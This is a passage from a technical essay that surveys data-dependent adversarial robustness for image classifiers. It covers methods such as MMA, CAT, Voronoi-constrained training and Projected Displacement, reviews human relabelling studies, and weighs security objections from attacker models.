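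Tolerance once also reduced the number of examples needed, but the 2026 bounds for a known perturbation type do not depend on $\gamma$ or on the number of dimensions. Its remaining advantage is that the methods are simpler. The tolerant learner trains one robust classifier. Montasser proves that a learner without tolerance must in general do at least as many training runs as the dual VC dimension, which can be exponential in $v$.

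Tolerance would also let a learner with the oracle succeed on the example at −3 and 3. If we require zero loss to be possible when both radii are 10% larger, $a + b$ is at most 5.45, so the correct boundaries fill an interval at least 0.54 long. Repeatedly halving the range from −3 to 3 finds a correct boundary after at most four trials. Without the oracle, the learner would still not know where that interval lies.

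However, a shared tolerance cannot replace an adaptive radius. On the three intervals, the adaptive radius ranges from 0.1 to 3, so covering this range from $r = 0.1$ would require a tolerance of 29. At radius 3, labelling the whole line positive is again optimal, so a learner could ignore the negative class and still satisfy the guarantee.

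## How has the idea been carried to real images?

Nobody knows the true class regions of photographs, so a method for images must build each image's region from training images or from a trained network. Such methods predate the two founding papers. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) credits Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) with first arguing that images differ in vulnerability because some lie closer to other classes. Their version of adversarial training gives every training image its own radius. In each pass through the data, it attacks each image at its current radius, then raises the radius if the attack fails and lowers it if the attack succeeds.

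### Radii that depend on the network

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, try to push the network's boundary away from each image. They define the margin of an image $x$ with label $y$ as the size of the smallest change that makes the network, with parameters $\theta$, mislabel it:

$$d_\theta(x, y) = \min \|\delta\| \text{ such that the network mislabels } x + \delta .$$

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) enlarges the margin of every correctly classified image up to a cap, and trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way. A suitable training step that lowers the loss at the smallest change that flips the label provably also enlarges the margin. For correctly classified images, MMA therefore moves each image to the nearest point on the current decision boundary and trains the network on it there. It approximates that point by running an ordinary attack and then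 searching along the attack's direction for the place where the label flips.

Training every image at the same radius tends not to help the images closest to the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues show that training at a radius larger than an image's margin does not necessarily enlarge that margin. Of the 500 CIFAR-10 training images they measured, 37.8% still had an $\ell_2$ margin below 0.05 after training at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

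In their tests on CIFAR-10, an MMA network was 84.4% accurate on unaltered images and 47.2% accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at that radius gave 85.1% and 46.5%. The advantage was larger at 16/255, where MMA reached 18.9% and ordinary adversarial training 12.3%. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in small steps to increase the loss and projects it back into the allowed $\ell_\infty$ ball whenever a step leaves it.

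Part of the advantage disappeared under stronger attacks. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and used it to re-test 49 published networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MMA network's accuracy fell to 41.4%, below the 44.0% of a network with standard adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), which proposes a way to assign radii that takes less computation, concludes that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training against such attacks. That is right for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Croce and Hein measured 91.4% for MMA and 88.5% for standard adversarial training.

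Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, start every image at radius zero and add 0.005 each time an attack at the larger radius fails, up to a cap of 8/255. They also soften the training label as the radius grows, reasoning that a good classifier should be less certain about an image that an attack has moved towards the boundary. At the cap, the label puts about 69% of its weight on the true class and spreads the rest randomly over all classes.

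On CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues' network was 93.5% accurate on unaltered images and 73.4% accurate under PGD at 8/255, far above the 52.7% they list for standard adversarial training. But its accuracy fell to 61.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different measure of error. They observe that networks trained with softened labels tend to look better under PGD. A second version of their method, with an additional loss term, reached 71.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. AutoAttack's first re-test included neither version, but 13 of the 49 networks it did include lost more than 10 percentage points, so the method's large gains need a stronger test.

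The varying radii also don't explain the benefit on their own. When Cheng and colleagues kept the radii but removed the softened labels, robust accuracy was not much better than with standard adversarial training.

All these radii depend on the network's current boundary, which may be in the wrong place. On the three intervals, a classifier that turns positive at 5.9 has a margin of 0.1 at the input 6, although the nearest negative input is four units away. Training may enlarge the margin later, but the margin never measures the distance to the other class. On CIFAR-10, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured allow a shared radius of 0.11, more than three times the cap of 8/255. If training settles on a smaller radius for some image, the cause is therefore what the network has managed to learn, not a nearby training image of another class. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial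 Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) similarly argues that the classes are far enough apart, but current training methods fail to find a suitable boundary between them.

### Regions bounded by other images

Adversarial training with Voronoi constraints, introduced in 2019, takes its regions from the data. A full Voronoi cell has one constraint for every other training image, which is too many to check at each step. So in their experiments, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell kept only the constraints from the 10 nearest images in each of the other classes. They dropped the constraints from images of the same class because they saw no benefit in stopping the adversary from moving towards those images.

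The region in the experiments is much larger than a Voronoi cell. It contains every point closer to the training image than to any selected image from another class, so it is a sample version of the neighborhood preserving region.

During training, an attack starts at the image, follows the gradient of the loss, and stops when the next step would leave the region. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared the resulting networks with ones that Madry and colleagues had trained at a fixed radius. On MNIST, the two were almost equally robust up to an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3, the radius used in the fixed-radius training. At 0.4, the new network was 76.3% accurate, compared with 2.6% for the older one.

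Part of this gap is due to the older network's smaller training radius. Retraining it for longer at a radius of 0.4 raised its average accuracy across all attack sizes from 67% to 76%, compared with 81% for the new network. On CIFAR-10, both networks averaged 29%. The new one was less accurate on unaltered images but more accurate under large changes.

These tests used the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and a repeated version of it. Both follow the gradient, which can be misleading on MNIST. In the AutoAttack re-test, a random search that uses no gradients lowered the reported accuracy of all nine MNIST networks. The 76.3% figure may therefore be too high, but it would have to fall a long way to erase the advantage over the original fixed-radius network.

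### Measuring a change by its direction

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, apply data-dependent regions to ImageNet. They observe that two changes of the same size can have very different effects, yet a ball must include both or neither. A photograph of a rose hip still shows a rose hip after heavy blurring, but an equally large change in another direction can turn it into a picture of something else.

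Their measure, Projected Displacement, depends on how far a change moves an image towards other classes. Suppose first that the true label $h^*(z)$ is known at every possible image $z$. A direction $u$, written as a vector of length 1, is unsafe at $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let $g^*(x, u)$ be the distance from $x$ to the edge of its class region in that direction. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

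$$d^*(x, \delta) = \sup_{u \text{ unsafe at } x} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{g^*(x, u)} .$$

The inner product $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the part of the change that points along $u$. Dividing it by $g^*(x, u)$ gives that part as a fraction of the distance to the edge. The threat is the supremum of this fraction over directions $u$, so a change straight to the edge has a threat of at least 1. A change is admissible if its threat does not exceed a chosen threshold.

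The true labels are perfectly robust at threshold 1. Any change that moves $x$ into another class has an unsafe direction and is longer than the distance to the edge, so its threat exceeds 1. An admissible change therefore leaves the true label the same. If a classifier changes its output after an admissible change, it is wrong at either the original image or the altered one, so every classifier that is not robust at threshold 1 mislabels some image. As with the founding definitions, this kind of robustness does not conflict with accuracy.

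The threat can also exclude harmless changes. Suppose a flat class boundary lies at distance 1 from $x$. A shift parallel to the boundary never reaches it, but has a threat above 1 if it is longer than 2. This is because the direction 45 degrees from the shift, toward the boundary, is unsafe. The distance to the boundary in that direction is $\sqrt2$, and a parallel shift of length 2 has a component of $\sqrt2$ along that direction. Similarly, the neighborhood preserving region at the input 0 leaves out the positive input 0.8.

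This exact version assumes that every possible image has a true label. The data provide no labels off the support, which is why the nearest-support rule was introduced. Anyone who applies Projected Displacement therefore needs a substitute for the missing labels.

### The version that uses training images

The substitute uses $k$ representative training images from each class. To choose them, Muthukumar and colleagues start with a random image and repeatedly add the one whose pixel vector points in the direction least similar to those already chosen. Each representative $\tilde x$ from a class other than that of $x$ supplies one unsafe direction,

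$$u = \frac{\tilde x - x}{\|\tilde x - x\|_2}.$$

The distance to the class boundary along $u$ is unknown, but it is at most $\|\tilde x - x\|_2$, because the label has changed at $\tilde x$. The method estimates it as $\beta \|\tilde x - x\|_2$, with $\beta = \frac12$. Setting $\beta = 1$ would allow changes along the whole path to the other image, including the last part, where the picture already shows the other class.

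At threshold $\epsilon$, the admissible set contains every change that satisfies

$$\langle \delta, u \rangle \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \text{ for every representative } \tilde x \text{ of another class}.$$

Each condition cuts the space along a flat wall and keeps the side that contains $x$. With 1,000 classes and $k = 50$, every image has 49,950 such walls. The region where all the kept sides overlap is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so an attack that leaves it is easy to bring back. Threat grows in proportion to the size of a change, so scaling the change down is enough. Muthukumar and colleagues also give a slower procedure that repeatedly moves the change to the wall whose condition it violates most.

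At threshold 1, the admissible set turns out to be a familiar region. Let $z = x + \delta$ be the altered image. Multiplying the condition by $\|\tilde x - x\|_2$ gives

$$2 \langle z - x, \tilde x - x \rangle \le \|\tilde x - x\|_2^2 .$$

Expanding the squared distance from $z$ to the representative gives

$$\|z - \tilde x\|_2^2 = \|z - x\|_2^2 - 2 \langle z - x, \tilde x - x \rangle + \|\tilde x - x\|_2^2 ,$$

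so the condition holds exactly when $\|z - x\|_2 \le \|z - \tilde x\|_2$. The set therefore contains the images that are at least as close to $x$ as to any representative of another class. This is Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's neighborhood preserving region under the $\ell_2$ norm, apart from ties, with the representatives in place of the opposite class region.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained on this region, but they used the 10 nearest images per class instead of 50 diverse ones. Muthukumar and colleagues cite neither paper and reached the region by asking which changes alter the label. This is some evidence that the region is a natural choice.

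The versions shrink the regions differently. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's factor $\kappa$ produces bounded regions, while lowering the threshold moves each boundary towards $x$ but leaves the region unbounded in any direction where it was already unbounded. For example, at the input 0 on the three intervals, $\kappa = 0.5$ gives the interval from −1.2 to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5, with 1.2 as the closest representative, gives everything below 0.3.

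### What fifty representatives can miss

ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so 50 representatives leave out most of them. The region is then larger than it would be with all the training images, and it may contain an image from another class. To prevent this, Muthukumar and colleagues recommend making $k$ large enough that replacing any training image with one from another class has a threat above 1. They report that $k = 20$ was enough on ImageNet, and that 50 was the most their computers could handle at a reasonable speed.

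Their condition means that each training image from another class is closer to some representative than to $x$. The regions of inputs with opposite labels can still overlap. Suppose the representatives on the three intervals are 0.9 and 6.5 for the positive class and 1.3 for the negative class. The condition then holds for every pair of inputs with opposite labels. But the region of the positive input 1 extends up to 1.15 and the region of the negative input 1.2 starts at 1.05, so no classifier can be correct throughout both.

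If every training image were a representative, regions from different classes would meet only at ties. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier would then be robust at every training image for any threshold below 1, as it is under the earlier sample-based scores. Using only some of the images removes this guarantee but makes the method practical. Even so, the 50,000 representatives for ImageNet require storing about 7.5 billion numbers.

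### Tests on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether a single threshold can separate changes that preserve the label from changes that do not. Their label-preserving changes were 150 common corruptions, made up of 30 styles (such as blur, noise, compression and snow) at five levels of severity. They averaged each corruption's threat over 5,000 validation images. For changes that do not preserve the label, they took the difference between two validation images from different classes.

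They compared Projected Displacement with the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms and with DreamSim, a perceptual distance, which compares the internal representations that a neural network computes for two images. DreamSim's developers fine-tuned it on a large collection of human judgements about which images look alike.

No $\ell_\infty$ threshold separated corruptions from changes of class well. Many corruptions were as large in $\ell_\infty$ as the difference between two unrelated photographs, and some mild blurs, noises and occlusions were already more than half that size. Projected Displacement and DreamSim could each be given a threshold that admitted most corruptions and excluded the changes of class. The threat under both measures also rose fairly steadily with the severity of the corruption, while $\ell_\infty$ size did not.

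The values below are for one photograph of a lionfish, with corruptions at severity 5. The first row gives the threat of a change that alters the class. The last row gives the cut-offs above which Muthukumar and colleagues called a change high-threat. Each cut-off is roughly half the average threat of changes that alter the class.

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
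| Change of class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| Cut-off | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Projected Displacement does better than DreamSim on noise and worse on brightness, and geometry explains both results. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of an image's 150,528 values has a total length of about 78. But its component along any fixed direction is typically only 0.2, and it is almost certainly below 1 along all 49,950 unsafe directions. Noise therefore gets a low threat because it points nowhere in particular. (The value in the table is higher than this would suggest, probably because pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so strong noise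 on average lightens dark pixels and darkens light ones.)

Brightening adds the same amount $b$ to every pixel value. If a representative is brighter than the image by $m$ on average, and the root-mean-square difference between the two is $s$, the threat from that representative is $2bm/s^2$. For example, brightening a dark picture by 0.3 has a threat of about 1.2 if $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.45$. The change counts as unsafe because it moves the pixel values towards those of brighter photographs, whatever those photographs show. The region depends on the training data, but movement towards another image is still measured with the $\ell_2$ norm.

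The test also uses unsafe changes that are easy to identify. It replaces one photograph with another, a far larger change than an adversary would need to make a picture ambiguous, and moving all the way to a representative has a threat of at least 2 by construction. The results show that the measure separates ordinary corruptions from complete replacements, but they provide little evidence about changes near the true boundary between two classes, where the choice of $\beta = \frac12$ matters most.

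Muthukumar and colleagues say that the measure isn't meant to rank safe changes by how different they look, so it can't replace a perceptual distance. It also doesn't detect images unlike any in the data, because it places no limit on movement in a safe direction. Its practical advantages are that it needs no pre-trained network or human judgements and that its sets are convex. The sets of images within a given DreamSim distance are not convex, so an attack can return to them only approximately. Neural perceptual distances are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

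### Adding what people know about the task

The measure can use information beyond the labels. One variant counts only the pixels in the main object, as identified by a separate segmentation program. In one example, a corruption of the background had a threat of 1.4 under the original measure and 0 under the variant. For a corruption of the object, the threat rose from 0.68 to 1.78 under the variant.

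Another variant multiplies the estimated distance to the class edge by a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller for more similar classes. Changing an English foxhound towards an Irish wolfhound then has a higher threat than a comparable change towards a fire engine, so the adversary is allowed less of it. As a result, the classifier has to be much more stable against confusing a dog with a vehicle than against confusing two breeds. The weights combine pixel distances, DreamSim distances and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so this variant no longer relies on the training images alone.

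### How robust are existing classifiers on these regions?

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. The adversary could make only changes whose $\ell_\infty$ size and threat were both at most 16/255. The most robust classifier, a large ConvNeXt network, was 25% accurate with the $\ell_\infty$ limit alone and 32% with both limits. The lowest-ranked, an XCiT network, rose from 4% to 17% and overtook one of the others. The remaining four gained 8 to 10 percentage points.

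They take the higher accuracies as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes. But any added limit gives the adversary fewer options, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot fall, whether the excluded changes are safe or unsafe. The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because they ran the standard AutoAttack for the $\ell_\infty$ ball and then moved each result into the smaller set, instead of searching that set for the most damaging change. They acknowledge that attacks designed for the new threat would often give lower accuracies.

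The threshold of 16/255 is also far below the threshold of 1 in their theorem. At 16/255, the adversary can move an image only about 3% of the way towards any representative, while at 1 it can move the image halfway. With a threshold of 1, the new limit would rarely exclude any $\ell_\infty$ change of size 16/255, because it could do so only if some representative differed from the image by less than 32/255 per value in root-mean-square terms. Two photographs from different classes are seldom that similar.

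If the region contains the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball for nearly all images, robust accuracy on the region can't be much higher than on the ball. It would then be at most about 25% for the best of these classifiers, and probably far lower, since the region extends well beyond the ball. These classifiers are therefore far from robust on the regions that the training images suggest, even though their developers trained them to resist small changes. Muthukumar and colleagues did not train a classifier on their regions, and they invite others to develop methods for doing so.

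### Learning the changes themselves

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use a different kind of data: pairs of an image and an altered version of it, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting. They train a generator $G$ that takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $v$ and produces an altered image. The admissible set is then

$$U(x) = \{G(x, v) : \|v\|_2 \le r\}.$$

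The generator takes both the image and $v$ as input, so the same $v$ can alter two images differently. This lets the set include realistic lighting changes that only a very large ball in pixel space would contain. Wong and Kolter used such learned sets to train classifiers to resist image corruptions and lighting changes.

These sets depend on examples of how images can change, whereas the founding definitions depend on where the other classes lie. The radius $r$ is the same for every image and the generator has no information about labels, so a set can include images from another class. The approach works well if the example pairs never change the class and the generator stays close to them. Its advantage is that the sets describe changes that somebody has observed, which distances between classes cannot do.

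### One network for many radii

Other recent work drops the single radius but does not derive a new one from the data. Hou and Liu (2026) note in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* that a network trained at one radius usually performs best at that radius. Training a separate network for each radius soon takes a lot of compute, so they use a single threat-conditional network that takes the radius $\epsilon$ as a second input.

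A small additional network turns $\epsilon$ into a scale and a shift for each channel, one of the parallel sets of features inside the main network. If $F(x)$ denotes the features at some layer, the adjusted features are

$$(1 + \Gamma(\epsilon)) \odot F(x) + B(\epsilon),$$

where $\Gamma(\epsilon)$ is the change of scale, $B(\epsilon)$ is the shift and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. During training, the method draws a radius at random, attacks the image within it and passes the same radius to the network. The addition increases the number of parameters by 4.6%.

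With a moderately sized network on CIFAR-10, this single conditional model was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, separately trained networks at all five radii tested. On unaltered images it was 93.9% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a network without adversarial training. Under PGD attacks of size 8/255 it was 45.2% accurate, compared with 43.1% for a network trained at that radius. The result did not hold for a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the conditional model was 21.8% accurate at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the network trained at that radius.

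This network covers many radii but does not adapt them to the data. The user supplies $\epsilon$, normally one value for a whole set of images, and each value produces a different classifier. Setting a different radius for each image, based on its distance to the other classes, would require knowing the image's label, which the classifier is supposed to predict. The methods based on training images avoid this problem during training and evaluation, when the correct labels are known.

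## Is the data distribution the right authority?

The adaptive region reflects which label changes the data justify. A user may care about something the distribution does not necessarily determine, such as whether people would still give the altered input its old label, or whether an opponent could produce that input.

### Small changes that alter what people see

The usual adversarial example changes a classifier's output but not what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the opposite failure, in which a small change alters what people see and the classifier's output stays the same. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test digit within a fixed limit. One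 author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest $\ell_\infty$ change | Automated alterations | Alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The same team tested a published classifier that is proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.4. On the automated alterations of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even where people now read a different digit.

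An undefended network did better. On the automated alterations of size 0.4 that had changed people's minds, it agreed with people 51% of the time, and five robust classifiers did so 8% to 27% of the time. (Three of the five were not designed for changes of this kind.)

The adaptive region does no better here than the ball. Yang and colleagues found that no MNIST test image lies within 0.812 of a training image with a different label, and half that distance is 0.406. If the training images stand in for the class regions, every one of these altered digits is inside the half-distance ball, so both founding definitions require the classifier to give it the original label. More MNIST data might not help. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinite supply might never include the altered ones.

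### What standard attacks do to photographs

These digits were designed to change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary attacks do this by accident. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each one.

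An image counted as valid if two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

If people correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, so a perfect score on the benchmark would require labels that people reject. This estimate is rough because all three human labellers belonged to the research team, CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the published figures imply that the labellers also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong.

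On CIFAR-10, too, an adaptive region based on the training images would be larger than the standard ball. Half the smallest distance from a test image to a differently labelled training image is 0.11, or about 28/255. The region would therefore contain all 727 invalid images, as well as many images changed three times as much.

### What later studies add

Recent work supports the general point, although little of it repeats the relabelling on a larger scale. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture audience that was shown two images attacked within 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience made the same mistakes as the classifier, labelling a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is relevant because 8/255 is the standard limit.

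*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a small study of visibility rather than labels. Ten people saw 40 images, all attacked under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack method but only about 30% of those from another, so changes within the same radius are evidently not always equally visible.

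Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator instead of small changes to find pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, such as one labeled a lion by one classifier and a garbage truck by the other. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of 1,008 pictures. The four classifiers tested matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

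The two classifiers disagree on every picture, so any human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four has to be 50%. The chance-level result is therefore less striking than it looks. The experiment could have shown that people sided with one classifier, but it did not. The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that were more accurate under attack did not agree noticeably more with people. All the classifiers were trained for fixed balls, so the study does not test adaptive regions, but it does show that robustness near the data does little to determine labels farther away.

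Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident of a chosen class. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class by the same measure. The figure was lower for more robust networks, but even for the best it was far above that of natural images.

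The nearest-support Bayes classifier has a similar trait by construction, because it assigns a class even to pure noise that a person would not put in any class.

### Is this a problem for the definition or for the data?

The relabelling studies count against the fixed ball at least as much as against the adaptive region, because the ball was justified entirely by the claim that nothing inside it changes class. Some digits turned into others at 0.3 while others kept their class at 0.4, which suggests that the limit differs between images, as the founding papers claimed. But the studies undermine the further claim that distances to the other class in the data give the right limit for each input.

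The best defence of that further claim is that MNIST is too narrow a distribution. Suppose the data included an altered digit, 0.4 away from the original, with the new label that people give it. The half-distance radius at the original would drop from at least 0.406 to at most 0.2, and the region would no longer contain the altered digit. If the distribution covered everything people might be asked to label, the region would follow their judgement much more closely. The defence works in principle, but somebody has to find and label the missing images, and the ball and the nearest-support rule were meant to avoid that work.

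A better distance metric would be hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new image perfectly by comparing it with one example per class, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

People are an imperfect authority too, because they can disagree about what an image shows. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated digits on which neural networks were undecided or disagreed, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. People disagreed on more than half of the 19,943 images. Each image received only about six answers, and one dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, so the true extent of disagreement is uncertain.

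Unlike a theory that assumes one true label for every image, a distribution can represent such disagreement as label noise. But this advantage, too, depends on ambiguous images being in the data, and standard benchmarks contain few of them. So I would not treat the adaptive region on those benchmarks as a guide to what people see.

### An attacker's limits are access and cost

The other objection comes from computer security. Gilmer and colleagues derive the rules from what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and from who moves first. In the situation closest to the usual theory, an attacker receives a random example and must keep the altered version indistinguishable from it. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of a real system that faces this threat.

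Most of their realistic attackers have more freedom. A spammer can make an image from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement, so there is no original input to draw a region around. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than computing a subtle pattern of stickers.

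The adaptive robust loss is an average over inputs drawn from the distribution, but an attacker may also choose which input to start from. They can keep submitting ordinary inputs, without perturbing them, until the classifier gets one wrong. If it errs on 5% of them, this takes 20 attempts on average.

For malware, these limits have little to do with distance. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so malware is almost as useful after a large change as after a small one. Some changes are still harder for the attacker than others. In the experiments of *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), one attack could enlarge a file by at most 5% and searched for 40 rounds at each of six levels. A much longer search would take a real attacker too much time. The distribution of programs doesn't reveal any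 of these limits.

### Little protection near a boundary

The adaptive robust loss requires the least robustness where the classes are closest, which is also where a small attack succeeds most easily. On the three intervals, the prediction at the input 1 has to withstand only shifts of less than 0.1. The nearest-support Bayes classifier has an adaptive robust loss of zero, yet an opponent who can shift inputs by 0.6 can defeat it on 36% of the data. Where two classes touch, the required radius falls to zero. At the input 7, by contrast, the required radius is 3, even if no opponent could move an input that far.

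The natural reply is that no accurate classifier could resist attacks near the boundary anyway. If an opponent can turn a malicious input into an exact copy of a harmless one, the classifier has to give both the same answer. If it labels the harmless input correctly, it must miss the forgery, whatever loss it was trained with.

However, the reply applies only when the opponent can cross the whole gap between the classes, and the adaptive region extends only halfway across it. Suppose the inputs in $[1.2, 2]$ are malicious and their senders can shift them by up to 0.15. The ideal boundary at 1.1 lets inputs below 1.25 escape detection, about 6% of the malicious ones. A boundary at 1.04 is just as accurate and catches them all. It leaves less room around the harmless inputs, which nobody is attacking. This asymmetry is normal in security, so *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*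 (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) alters only examples of the malicious or high-risk class during training.

The reply also fails when a disguised input is closer to the wrong class. Suppose each program is described by two numbers, its padding in megabytes and a score for malicious behaviour. The only malware is at $(0, 1)$ and the only harmless program is at $(3, 0)$. Adding 3 MB of useless padding moves the malware to $(3, 1)$, which is 3 away from where it started but only 1 away from the harmless program. The altered malware is outside the neighborhood preserving region, and the nearest-support Bayes classifier classifies it as harmless. A detector that uses only the score is equally accurate on the data and catches the malware however much padding its author adds.

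*Phantomware* (2026) counts every version of a piece of malware that still works as an admissible variant, however far it is from the original. A detector can classify all these variants correctly, and then no attack of this type can succeed. Because a working variant is still malware, resisting the attack means classifying the variant correctly.

Even when accuracy and resistance conflict, a defender may prefer resistance. Suppose a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and attackers can perfectly imitate harmless inputs. If half of all inputs are malicious, rejecting everything does a tenth as much harm as using the accurate classifier. If only 1% are malicious, rejecting everything does about ten times as much harm. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for trained networks, in which one robust network is worth its lower ordinary accuracy only if attackers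 are present at least 7.1% of the time. The data distribution alone doesn't include the harm from each kind of error or the future frequency of attacks.

### Can data stand in for knowledge of the attacker?

Sometimes they can, in part. Erdemir and colleagues replace the ball with a set that allows larger changes in some directions than in others,

$$\{\delta : \|\Omega \delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\},$$

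where the matrix $\Omega$ can encode expert knowledge or statistics of the data. One choice measures changes by the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. For example, suppose two features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 then has size 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 has size 4.47, because the data rarely vary in that way.

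Erdemir and colleagues ran their main test on a public collection of Windows programs, each described by 2,381 features. The attacks added bytes to malware without affecting what it does, which altered only three groups of features. An expert who knows this can restrict the input changes used in training to those groups. The researchers compared this expert version with several that used only statistics of the data, keeping the average size of the changes about equal.

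Every non-uniform version resisted the attacks better than training with a uniform ball, and the same was true for credit risk and spam. On the Windows programs, the version based on the covariance of harmless files came closest to the expert version at all but one of the sizes tested. So the distribution carries some information about useful defences, perhaps because malware authors try to make their files resemble harmless ones.

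The same idea fixes the padding example. If padding typically varies by 10 MB between programs and the score by 0.5, dividing each feature by its typical variation puts the padded malware 0.3 from the original and 2 from the harmless program. The adaptive region then includes the padded malware. But this works only because the feature that varies most is also easy for attackers to change, and someone has to know that about the attackers. Erdemir and colleagues use sets with the same shape and size for every input, so their results support data-dependent directions, but not a separate radius for each input.

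### Good prediction and protection

Robustness can mean that a classifier changes its label only where the data justify the change. This is part of predicting well, and it matters even if nobody attacks. Gilmer and colleagues criticize work that claims to improve security, but they accept small perturbations as a way to study how classifiers behave on new inputs. Robustness can also mean protection, which depends on whether a particular opponent, with particular means, can make the classifier give a wrong answer.

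The main theorems in both founding papers, on accuracy and convergence, are about prediction. None is about what an opponent can do, so the security objection doesn't refute them.

The motivation in both papers is mostly protection. Chowdhury and Urner mention self-driving cars, where manipulated inputs could be fatal. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri write that larger regions let a classifier defend against larger attacks where the classes are far apart. The regions guarantee some protection, but whether it is enough depends on how much an attacker can change an input, which someone has to establish separately.
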